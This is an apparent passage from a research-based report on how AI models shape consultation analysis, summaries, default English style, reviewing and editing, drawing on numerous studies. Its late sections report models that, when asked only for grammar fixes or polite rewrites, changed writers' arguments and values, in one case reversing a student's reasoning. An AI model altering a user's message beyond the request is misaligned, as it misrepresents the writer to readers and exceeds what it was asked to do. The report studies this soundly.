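F1 = 2 × themes in common / (themes from Consult + themes from the official)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the official decides on A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The average was 0.76, and officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of replies. In an earlier test, two people working on the same replies scored 0.81 against each other. UK Government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports 0.79 and 0.82 for a later call for views on the water industry, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. By these figures, Consult agrees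 with people about as well as they agree with each other. But the officials in Scotland saw Consult's answer before making their own decision and spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply, so some may have accepted themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes by frequency, which they describe as the key driver of policy recommendations. After the officials' corrections, the average theme moved about one place, although in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. Ranking by frequency follows the same proportional rule, so in the speed-limit consultation it would put access last, however accurately the tool counted.

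An average score can also hide the loss of a whole theme. Suppose the list omitted the theme of access, and the tool assigned every other reply correctly. It would score 1 on 920 replies and 0 on the 80 about access, for an average of 0.92, and the two biggest themes would still rank first and second.

Missing themes were a weakness in the Scottish test. Consult and the officials could label a reply "Other" if no theme fitted. Consult did so 47 times and the officials 793 times. Some of those labels were slips or a way to record a negative reply, but officials also used "Other" for themes they thought important. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which Consult had condensed before the sorting began. Keeping more of that list would be a simple improvement. The usual method can also miss themes, because analysts draw them up after reading only some of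 the replies, whereas Consult processes all of them.

In 2025, a UK Government press release said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every reply, though they would still review the themes and the sorting. Researchers did more of the checking themselves for a consultation on council tax, described in the Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax*. Three models voted on the themes for each reply, and staff reviewed the results of every round at least three times, corrected mistakes and reran the models until they were accurate enough. The extra checking probably reduces the savings, but it gives staff more chances to notice a rare concern.

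At least seven US federal agencies also report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. They tested a different task, in which models read a proposed rule and suggested changes themselves. For most models, the suggestions overlapped most with comments from government bodies, covering up to 68% of the claims in those comments, and least with comments from labour unions, covering as little as 26%. Telling the models to write as particular kinds of people didn't remove the difference. An official who uses an assistant to predict objections before any comments arrive may therefore hear less about workers' concerns than the comments will contain.

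### When only the person's gender changes

If two care records differ only in the person's gender, their summaries should be the same, however much space one thinks each concern deserves. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with social workers' notes on the care needs of 617 older people in London. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a version of each note with the gender swapped, and discarded notes that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019 then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

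Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences, but Gemma's did. In one summary, a man went into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". When the same person was described as a woman, the summary mentioned only health complications after a fall. Rickman checked 54 medical terms and found that the models had made up very few, so Gemma had mostly left diagnoses out of the women's summaries rather than adding them to the men's.

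Rickman separates differences in which topics a model includes from differences in how it words the same topic. The first kind is called inclusion bias, a term from *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), where it means that a person's demographic group affects whether a summary mentions them. Leaving out a diagnosis works like agenda-setting, since the care manager never learns of the problem. Differences in wording are closer to framing. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It wrote more often about women than men that they managed well "despite" their difficulties.

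The average difference was much smaller than the examples suggest. In the men's summaries, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and about 8% more about mental health. But councils allocate care by need, and a person whose diagnoses are missing could wait longer for help even if the average is nearly equal. Rickman didn't test whether care managers make different decisions after reading such summaries. Both models were small versions, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the notes were at most 500 words long, so the results are weak evidence about current products or full case files. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma shows that a developer can avoid the problem, and that a council should test a model before buying it.

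### An early GPT-3 and texts from other countries

A summary can also replace the values in a text with different ones. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 with an early GPT-3. OpenAI had given the model very little training in following instructions, and about 93% of its training text was in English. The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differ from those common in the United States, asked the model for several summaries of each, and discussed as a team whether the summaries had kept those values.

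| Text | Summaries | Kept the values, according to the team | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 | Warned that the state would confiscate all guns |
| Simone de Beauvoir on male domination | 9 | 3 | Claimed that women like dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 | Called for limits on immigration |
| French government on secularism | 12 | 1 | Described a reaction to the rise of Islamism |
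| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 | Dismissed the UN's opinions about women as all bad |

Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes to the American outlook of much of the training text. That is plausible for the firearms law, since the altered summary also urged Australians to contact their representatives and defend their right to self-defence. But the model handled an American speech by Malcolm X just as badly, producing text so offensive that the team didn't publish it. The model had very little training in following instructions, so it may have continued each text with the sort of commentary that often accompanies it online. That commentary would still bring in its writers' values, but part of the problem would be that the model failed to summarise at all.

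The team also suggests that texts negotiated by many countries are harder to distort, because their drafters settled on widely acceptable language. The evidence for this is weaker than the table implies. One of the seven summaries of the UN convention that the team accepted says that abortion is a human right, although the passage mentions only a right to decide on the number and spacing of children. The team also counts as stable a UNESCO text which says that people who develop and use AI should reduce its environmental damage, but several summaries praise AI as a tool against climate change.

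OpenAI has since replaced this version of GPT-3, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. When the team returned to the work in 2025, it re-examined the old outputs. Rickman's study of care notes and Trhlik and colleagues' study of forced choices between countries involve later models, but neither tests whether a summary preserves the values of a foreign law or speech. Current assistants follow instructions far better and would probably make fewer crude mistakes. But a model could still make subtler changes, such as softening a firm legal principle into one side of a debate, and a researcher would have to compare the summary with the original to notice them.

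## What kind of English do models write by default, and why?

A councillor who asks a model for a letter to residents about the speed limit rarely says which kind of English to use, so the model uses its default. This is formal and polished, and seems to be closer to American usage than to other national standards. It probably comes from the mix of text on the web, the filters developers apply to that text, and the tastes of the people who rate answers. Scientific papers have moved slightly in the same direction since ChatGPT appeared, though some of the change began earlier.

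### Register, dialect and standard variety

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation. A council officer might write "The Council regrets that it cannot approve your application" in a letter and "Sorry, they turned it down" in a text to a friend.

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a group of speakers, often because they come from the same region or community. In African American English, "she be working" means she works regularly, while "she working" means she is working now. These forms follow rules, as Standard English does.

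A standard variety is the form of a language that schools teach and official publications use, and English has several. British writers write "colour" and "at the weekend" where Americans write "color" and "on the weekend". Indian newspapers use "prepone" to mean moving a meeting to an earlier time. Nigeria also has its own standard English, which is a separate language from Nigerian Pidgin.

Communities also differ in what they consider polite writing. "Send me the figures by Friday" is efficient in one office but rude in another, where the writer would first ask after the reader's family. "Hi Sam" is a normal opening in many American companies, while "Respected Sir" is a courteous one in Indian official letters. A model translating an English letter into French has to decide how familiar the two people are in order to choose between *tu* and *vous*. Readers are also used to different amounts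 of hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "suggests" to soften a claim, so some may find a plain claim arrogant while others may find a hedged one weak. Spelling can matter too, since a British resident who gets a council letter about "neighborhood safety" may suspect that nobody local wrote it.

### What a model changes when it revises a text

One way to find a model's default English is to have it revise other people's writing. Utami and Sasano (2026) did this with abstracts of computational linguistics papers in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (L1 means native language). They trained a classifier to guess whether an abstract's authors were American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Then they had GPT-4o revise the abstracts, using prompts asking for anything from light proofreading to a full rewrite for fluency.

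Among abstracts from before 2016, the classifier recognised 56% of the British ones before GPT-4o revised them and 11% afterwards. For American ones, the figure rose from 70% to 77%. The classifier also began to label many other abstracts American, so only about a third of those it labelled American were. Few of the British authors can have needed help with their grammar, so GPT-4o had probably replaced a lot of usage that was already correct.

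The American label may be misleading, though, because the classifier also overused the Korean label after the revision. Of the abstracts it labeled Korean, 45% had Korean authors, down from 81% before the revision. GPT-4o presumably doesn't write like a Korean linguist, so the classifier may default to these two labels when an abstract contains few clues. The safer conclusion is that revision removes traces of where a writer comes from. The nationalities are also estimates, which Utami and Sasano based on names and university affiliations.

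Vocabulary is another measure of models' default English. Utami and Sasano cite a 2025 study by Kobak and others, which found that words such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" became more than 1,000% more frequent in scientific writing between 2022 and 2024. These words are formal but not especially American, so the default isn't simply the English of an average American.

Linguists who use the models describe much the same style. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), five sociolinguists answer questions about their experience with these tools. Christian Mair reports that models asked for British English can't maintain even British spelling beyond a few paragraphs. Iker Erdocia finds that many drafts by early-career researchers overuse dashes and trailing "-ing" clauses. He calls such texts correct but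 "somewhat formulaic". These are experts' impressions, not counts, but a council can easily check Mair's observation with a long document.

### Where the default comes from

The web over-represents some writers. Maria Kuteeva, another of the five sociolinguists, points to sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose contributors are disproportionately young men from rich Western countries. Utami and Sasano cite a 2025 editorial in *Nature* that describes training text as heavily weighted towards Standard American English.

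A model can also exaggerate a majority in its training text. If 70% of the relevant text has "color" and 30% has "colour", a model that always picks the most likely word will write "color" every time unless something in the request points to Britain. With more randomness in its word choice, it could come closer to 70%, but few users would want a letter that switches between spellings.

Developers then filter the web text, which requires some definition of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues reconstructed the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. It favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books, and articles that Reddit users had linked to. When they ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers, it was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school, or from a wealthier, better educated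 or more urban area. Its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as whether a news source was factually reliable. That filter is no longer current, and companies say little about the ones they use now, but any filter that learns from examples of "good" text will favour writing that resembles those examples.

Juzek and Ward argued in 2025 that models overuse words such as "delve" because of post-training, in which people reward answers that sound polished. Polish is one of the few things a rater can judge with confidence when they have a few minutes to compare two answers on an unfamiliar subject. Companies can also give a model explicit instructions about tone, which would add to what it has already learned.

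Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to today's products. One hint is that Utami and Sasano's classifiers recognised Chinese authors' abstracts at least as easily in 2023–2025 as before 2016. Utami and Sasano suggest that many of these authors use Chinese models, which learned from a different mix of text, but they had no record of which tools the authors used.

### Scientific papers and American English

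If many researchers use the same few models, the models' style should start to appear in their published writing. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country.

They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then calculated each paper's average similarity to the papers in its field and year whose authors all worked in the United States. The average was 0.82, where 1 means identical.

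To identify papers written with AI, the researchers started from 65 words that earlier studies had linked to ChatGPT. They kept those that had become at least four times as common in a field by 2024, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract had at least one of them. About 6% of the sample met this test. They then estimated the effect by comparing two gaps:

effect in 2024 = (AI-assisted − other papers, in 2024) − (AI-assisted − other papers, in 2022)

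The second gap matters because some people wrote "intricate" before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, papers with words like this were already 0.004 closer to American writing than other papers. By 2024 the gap had roughly doubled, so the effect is about 0.004. Filimonovic and colleagues report the effect as an increase of 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024.

The change is small, about an eighth of the standard deviation among papers, but slightly larger than the difference associated with having a co-author in an English-speaking country, which was 0.003. It was larger for teams from a single country than for international ones, and larger where the local language is further from English. One would expect this pattern if researchers were using AI in place of a colleague who is fluent in English.

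American authors use ChatGPT too, so everyone may be converging on ChatGPT's style and not on American English. To check this, Filimonovic and colleagues repeated the comparison with American papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, and got a similar result. It is harder to separate style from subject, because SciBERT's numbers reflect both. The researchers suspect that similarity in the life sciences fell in 2023 because fewer people were writing about Covid. Comparing papers within each journal and year reduces this problem. It is also harder to establish who used AI, because a marker word is only a clue. When the researchers required two such words, the effect appeared only in 2024.

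Other evidence suggests that AI added to a trend already under way. Utami and Sasano's better classifier identified the authors' background correctly for 73% of abstracts from before 2016, 65% from 2016 to 2022 and 63% from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant. It coincides with the arrival of much better machine translation, although the papers' topics and authors also changed. With 50 abstracts per group and period, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of ChatGPT.

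In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Words grew longer and the prose harder to read, but this too started before authors could have used ChatGPT. Vocabulary became more varied, which Kosch and colleagues take as evidence against homogenisation.

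Papers can become more alike even as each one uses a more varied vocabulary, for example if every author replaces "important" with the same five synonyms. A better test of homogenisation is how often different papers share four-word phrases. This measure rose from 2021 but had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of ChatGPT also became less common after peaking around 2024. At this conference, at least, it seems that either authors noticed the style and began avoiding it, or newer models write differently.

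### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

An experiment can show what people would have written without help, which published papers can't. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports one with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some participants suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed and could be accepted with the Tab key.

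The suggestions had a Western slant. The most common phrases included "is pizza because" for food and "is christmas because" for festivals. Indian participants still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with 53% of the characters in their final texts coming from the model, compared with 42% for Americans. Indian participants also had to edit suggestions slightly more often. Both groups finished faster with the suggestions, but each accepted suggestion saved Indian participants less effort than it saved Americans.

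With suggestions, the Indian participants' texts became more like the American ones in both content, such as the foods people named, and style. Some participants described their own food and festivals as if for a Western reader. An Indian writing to another Indian doesn't need to explain what Diwali is, so explaining it changes who the text seems to be for.

The experiment probably encouraged people to accept suggestions, because they were paid a fixed fee and had to write at least 50 words about something that mattered only to the researchers. People might resist suggestions more when writing to a real boss. GPT-4o is also an old model. In a preliminary check, it gave Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian, so the slant came from its predictions when it had little context. But the model has the least context during the first few words of a text, when the writer is still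 deciding what to say.

### Asking for another variety

A user can ask for another variety of English, but the model may produce a caricature. Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite the abstract of one of her papers in Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research", which is Nigerian Pidgin and would be out of place in any academic journal. Similarly, Mair's attempt to get Jamaican English produced text full of Jamaican Creole. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher, got Pidgin from a different assistant.

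Each of these examples rests on one or a few prompts, so they don't show how often the mistake happens, but it is easy to explain. Standard Nigerian English differs fairly subtly from British English, and much of it is unlabelled online. Text that people call Nigerian is more likely to stand out. Airemionkhale sees some good in the result, because even a confused version makes the variety more visible, and people confuse the two as well. But a Nigerian council that asked for a letter in Nigerian English and got Pidgin would probably go back to American English.

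Earlier studies tested how models respond when the user writes in a dialect. Fleisig and others found in 2024 that ChatGPT's replies kept features of Standard American English far more often than features of other varieties, by a margin of over 60%. Speakers of the other varieties judged many replies condescending or stereotyped. Also in 2024, Hofmann and others reported in *Nature* that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the same models described Black Americans favourably when asked directly.

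Those models are now old, but newer models that follow instructions better don't necessarily treat dialect better. In Fleisig's tests, GPT-4 understood other varieties better than its predecessor did, but was more prone to stereotypes when it imitated them. A model has to know a variety well to imitate it without exaggerating its best-known features.

### How newer models judge other people's style

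Models also grade writing, and some academics use them to help review papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested whether style affects the grades. They took 504 papers submitted to a large AI conference, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways without changing the science. One version had features typical of native English writers and another had features typical of non-native writers. For example, the native version used "no straightforward matter" where the non-native one used "difficult". The other two versions sounded confident and cautious, respectively. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

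The table shows how often one version of a paper scored higher than the other for three of the reviewers. In the remaining cases, the two versions tied.

| Reviewer | Native style higher | Non-native style higher | Confident higher | Cautious higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |

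None of the six reviewers had a significant preference between the native and non-native styles. The test could detect such a preference, since the first three models all clearly preferred the native version when the researchers told them to give substantial weight to style. This is good news for many second-language authors, but the test covered only a mild form of the problem, because the non-native versions were grammatical and ready for publication, and none was in a dialect.

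All six reviewers scored the confident versions higher than the cautious ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% of the papers would have passed only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one. These figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary author, because the cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. But two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, so some authors could gain by removing the few hedges they have.

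The preference penalizes a convention that readers of science have good reasons to want. It could also spread, because developers use models as well as people to grade answers during training. A model that rewards confident wording when grading would train another model to write that way, even if no human rater had asked for it.

### For and against a standard default

The best argument for defaulting to a standard variety of English is that more people can read it. Second-language readers have usually studied a standard variety, and residents from many backgrounds need to understand a letter about the speed limit. This supports using some standard variety, but not necessarily the American one. In a British town, British English would be at least as clear and would look less foreign.

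A standard default can also protect writers from prejudiced readers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is in a non-native style. They also cite a study in which submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries did worse even after adjustment for other differences. Authors used to need a fluent colleague or a paid editor to avoid this, but a cheap AI assistant can now do much of the editing. Kuteeva, who edits a journal, says fewer manuscripts now go back for language checks. It would be unfair to ask a junior researcher to risk rejection for the sake of linguistic diversity.

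But the assistant doesn't remove the prejudice, and it may even raise the standard writers are expected to meet, because unpolished submissions stand out more when most are polished. Erdocia, who works in Dublin, writes "avail of" as Irish people do, and both AI tools and human reviewers mark it as an error. The less often readers see such usage, the more easily they will mistake it for an error.

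Airemionkhale rarely uses AI for her own writing because she is afraid of losing her voice. Even so, she now avoids "delve" and "underscore" so that reviewers won't think a machine wrote her work, and an AI detector gave a high score to a paper she wrote alone. Filimonovic and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors disproportionately flag non-native writing.

A standard variety is a sensible guess when a model knows nothing about the writer or the reader. The case for it is much weaker once the writer's draft uses another variety, because the draft is evidence of what the writer wants. A model that changes Erdocia's "avail of" without being asked doesn't make the sentence any clearer to Irish readers.

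### Will everyone end up writing alike?

Millions of people accepting a model's wording could change the language a lot, even if each of them changes it only slightly. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this process mathematically. The paper uses no data from real writers, so it can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they hold.

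Each author has a preferred style, which the researchers represent as a set of frequencies, such as how often the author uses particular words or sentence types. An author who keeps using an assistant with a fixed style ends up at a mixture of the two:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

Here λ measures how far the author conforms, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose one author prefers to hedge 20% of sentences and another 60%, while the assistant hedges 30%. If λ is 0.5 for both, they end up at 25% and 45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If λ is 0.9, they end up at 29% and 33%.

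In this model, retraining the assistant on what its users write moves the common style but leaves the gap between authors unchanged when everyone conforms equally, although such retraining is often said to make things worse. With λ at 0.5 and both authors counting equally, the assistant would settle at 40% and the authors at 30% and 50%, still 20 points apart. An assistant that learned only from its own user would eventually match that user, and the authors would return to 20% and 60%. In simulations with 100 authors, diversity was about three times as high with full personalisation as with none.

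Thejaswi and colleagues then ask how much authors would choose to conform. Let b be the benefit of writing in the expected style, c the cost of giving up one's own, and θ the value of standing out from others. For identical authors, with b greater than 2θ, the level each one chooses and the level that would be best for the group are:

λ chosen = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ best = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

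If b is 3 and the other two are 1, authors choose 0.67, although 0.5 would be better for everyone. Each author considers what they lose by blending in, but not what others lose from having one fewer distinctive writer to contrast with. If nobody values standing out, θ is 0 and the level authors choose is also the best one for everyone. That may be nearly true for safety instructions, where readers benefit from uniform wording, but hardly for novels or political speeches.

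The mathematical model assumes that each author's λ stays fixed, but words typical of ChatGPT became less common at CHI after their peak. Kosch and colleagues also cite work by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several of these words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI. Writers can evidently conform less when a style becomes embarrassing. They may find it harder to change habits that nobody notices, such as sentence structure, so the decline of "delve" is only partly reassuring. The mathematical model also leaves out the influence of colleagues, editors and everything else people read, and developers can change an assistant's style whenever they like.

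The main result in the argument about the group's loss assumes that each author departs from the common style in a way unrelated to anyone else's. This assumption is a bigger problem for dialects, because speakers of a dialect depart from the common style in the same way. If one of two Nigerian authors switches to American English, the other becomes more distinctive, which is a benefit to both in the mathematical model. The author who keeps writing Nigerian English would probably disagree, because a dialect needs other users.

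## Does help with wording change what a writer says?

A model asked to polish a draft can change its message as well as its style, though people who ask for this help usually assume it won't. Some edits leave the meaning alone, such as correcting "recieve" in a councillor's letter to residents. But if the councillor writes "I'm not convinced the new limit is worth the money" and the model returns "The new limit raises important questions about cost and safety", the new sentence is smoother but leaves out the councillor's doubts.

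In experiments, models often changed what a writer said, sometimes even when asked only to fix the grammar. People who let a model write much of an essay took sides less often, and comments that a model rewrote to be "constructive" lost some of their conservative values. There is less evidence on how often writers would keep such changes, or whether the help changes what they believe.

### Essays on money and happiness

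*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. The other 45 wrote without a model.

Of the 55 people who used the model, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of it. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays without a model had been neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would have been.

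The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns and drew more on statistics and expert opinion. Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users rated their own essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

The neutrality could easily have come from the model's answers. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, GPT-4o-mini's answer described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted" and ended with the point that extra income matters less above a certain level. The participant took the arguments for one side and wrote an essay in favour. Pasting in the whole answer would have produced a neutral essay. The model's neutrality may come from post-training, since Bhatia and colleagues found that training on conversations with an older OpenAI model made a small model far more neutral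 on immigration.

But the 70% figure doesn't show that the model made anyone neutral, because participants chose how much to use it. The researchers randomized only who had access. Someone without a firm view on money has more reason to ask a model what to write, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. A participant who was bored by the task might also have relied heavily on the model and written a neutral essay. The random assignment supports only a comparison of all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't. That comparison would probably understate the effect of heavy use, since the 55 include 12 who refused the model's text.

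Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. But the questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits and didn't ask about money and happiness, so there is no record of those opinions. Without one, we can't tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented a writer who had taken a side or suited one who hadn't.

### Editing an essay that already exists

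The second study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote a newspaper-style essay for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the students revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which are among their companies' smaller models, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

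Each model received five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The researchers call the second "minimal" editing, but the prompt asked for a rewrite, so large changes under that instruction don't show that a model ignored a request for restraint. The grammar instruction is a much better test of whether a model follows such a request.

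To measure the changes, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, the kind of number list that Filimonovic and colleagues used to compare papers with American writing. The numbers work like coordinates on a map. A draft is one point, its revision is another, and the arrow between them shows how far the text moved and in which direction:

shift = embedding of the revision − embedding of the draft

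If each text had two numbers, a draft at (0.2, 0.5) and a revision at (0.5, 0.9) would give a shift of (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the researchers reduced them to the two dimensions in which the essays differed most.

The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, and into a part of the map with no human essays. Grammar edits also moved the essays in that direction. GPT-5-mini generally made the largest changes and Claude Haiku the smallest.

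One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, kept the conclusion but changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means nearly the opposite and no longer supports the conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can "truly reap their advantages". None of these changes was needed to correct the student's grammar.

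The change was subtler in another essay, whose author thought self-driving cars would do society more harm than good. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit limited that judgement to "the near term" and added a call for cautious testing to continue. A reader would still think the author was a sceptic, but a more moderate one.

### What the distance can miss

The distance between embeddings is a poor measure of how much an argument has changed. Two sentences with nearly the same words can have very similar embeddings even if they contradict each other, so the measure could miss an edit like Claude Haiku's, which reversed the student's reason by swapping the advantages and the disadvantages. If a model instead replaces a chatty opening with formal prose, the essay's embedding may change a lot even though the writer's position is the same. A test of the assumption needs to separate topic, style and opinion,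 but an embedding mixes them.

The models also changed the style a lot by other measures. The researchers compared how often each word occurred before and after a revision, on a scale where 0 means identical frequencies and 1 means no words in common. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48 and those of the other two models scored higher. In general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used more emotional words, both positive and negative. The students changed their use of pronouns and emotional words much less.

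Someone has to read the essays to tell whether their message changed. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits tended to make essays more favourable to self-driving cars. Their evidence for this is a set of examples, whereas the embedding results cover all 86 essays, and the examples are mixed. The sceptical essay stayed sceptical when GPT-5-mini revised it. A second student, who opened with a friend's car accident, had weighed both sides and ended up wary of the technology. GPT-5-mini's general revision of that essay expressed support for the technology's "continued development and careful integration", though the narrator still wouldn't buy a self-driving car.

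That student's own revision also changed the message, coming out clearly against self-driving cars. People often change their minds while revising an argument, so a shift in meaning isn't a fault in itself. But the student chose to oppose the technology, whereas GPT-5-mini changed the message without being asked to.

The expert's comments also complicate the result for grammar, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model given both the comments and an instruction to fix the grammar had two conflicting requests. As measured by one of the two embedding programs, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini moved the essays 0.033 and 0.042 with the comments, and 0.012 and 0.013 without them. A plain request for grammar fixes is therefore probably safer than the main result suggests, but the writer still needs to reread the essay, since a reversed argument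 may barely change these measurements.

### Peer reviews with different priorities

The third study looked at peer reviews, which affect other people's careers. Papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, receive written reviews and scores from other researchers. The detector Pangram classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as machine-written. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one fully human review and one fully machine-written review, then had a language model pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

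The table shows some of the largest differences, converted to shares of all reviews.

| Point raised in the review | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Poor generalisation as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Poor scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

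Machine-written reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and importance, and more on whether its methods would work elsewhere or at a larger scale. They also gave higher scores. The study's abstract reports a difference of a full point, but the averages in its results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between the papers can't explain these results, but differences between the reviewers might. Someone who has a model write a review may have read the paper less carefully, and a reviewer who hasn't struggled through a badly written paper has no reason to complain about the writing. Pangram can also misclassify reviews, and the model that labelled the strengths and weaknesses may have treated machine-written text differently from human text.

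This study also covers more than help with wording, because the model wrote the entire review. Pangram found that a further 39% of reviews had partly generated or edited text. Those reviews would better test whether a reviewer can use a model for the prose and keep their own judgement, but the study compared only fully generated reviews with fully human-written ones. The results still matter to authors, because a researcher has less reason to work on making a paper readable if a fifth of reviewers hardly mention clarity.

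### "Constructive" comments on divisive topics

Asking a model to change an argument's tone can also affect the values in it. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) had people in India and the United States reply to hostile Reddit threads about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4, now an old model, rewrote 234 of the replies to be constructive. The prompt defined constructive as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful, and gave the writer's country and position on the issue.

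The researchers identified the values in each version using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, which includes tradition, security, benevolence (care for others) and universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone). GPT-4 labelled the values first, and two of the researchers checked and corrected its labels. Across 336 pairs of comments, including 102 from a second group of writers, the rewrites expressed conservative values less often and benevolence and universalism more often. The overall difference was statistically significant but small.

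The rewrites also often moved the writer's position towards neutrality or support, mostly when the writer opposed same-sex marriage or Islam. One Indian participant wrote that same-sex marriage should not be legal because it would harm India's heritage and culture. GPT-4's polite rewrite contradicted this with the claim that legalisation "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage".

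Part of the change follows from the request. A writer who asks for balance can't object to a more balanced result, and some of the original comments relied on sweeping claims about Muslims that a fact-based rewrite should drop. But a writer can be respectful without changing sides. "I oppose same-sex marriage because I believe marriage is a sacred tradition" is civil and keeps both the position and the value behind it.

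Shahid and colleagues then showed 180 other people pairs of comments without revealing how they were written, and asked which version better matched their own values. Each person saw comments by writers from their own country who shared their position. Opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam more often chose the human version, while supporters more often chose GPT-4's. Giving everyone the same help with tone may therefore serve one side better than the other.

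Some people will welcome the shift towards more tolerant comments, because hostile ones hurt the groups they target. A forum can reduce that harm openly by removing abuse or asking the writer to try again. If it publishes a more tolerant opinion under the writer's name, it will mislead readers about what their neighbours think, and the writer may have to defend a view they don't hold.

### Can the help change the writer's mind?

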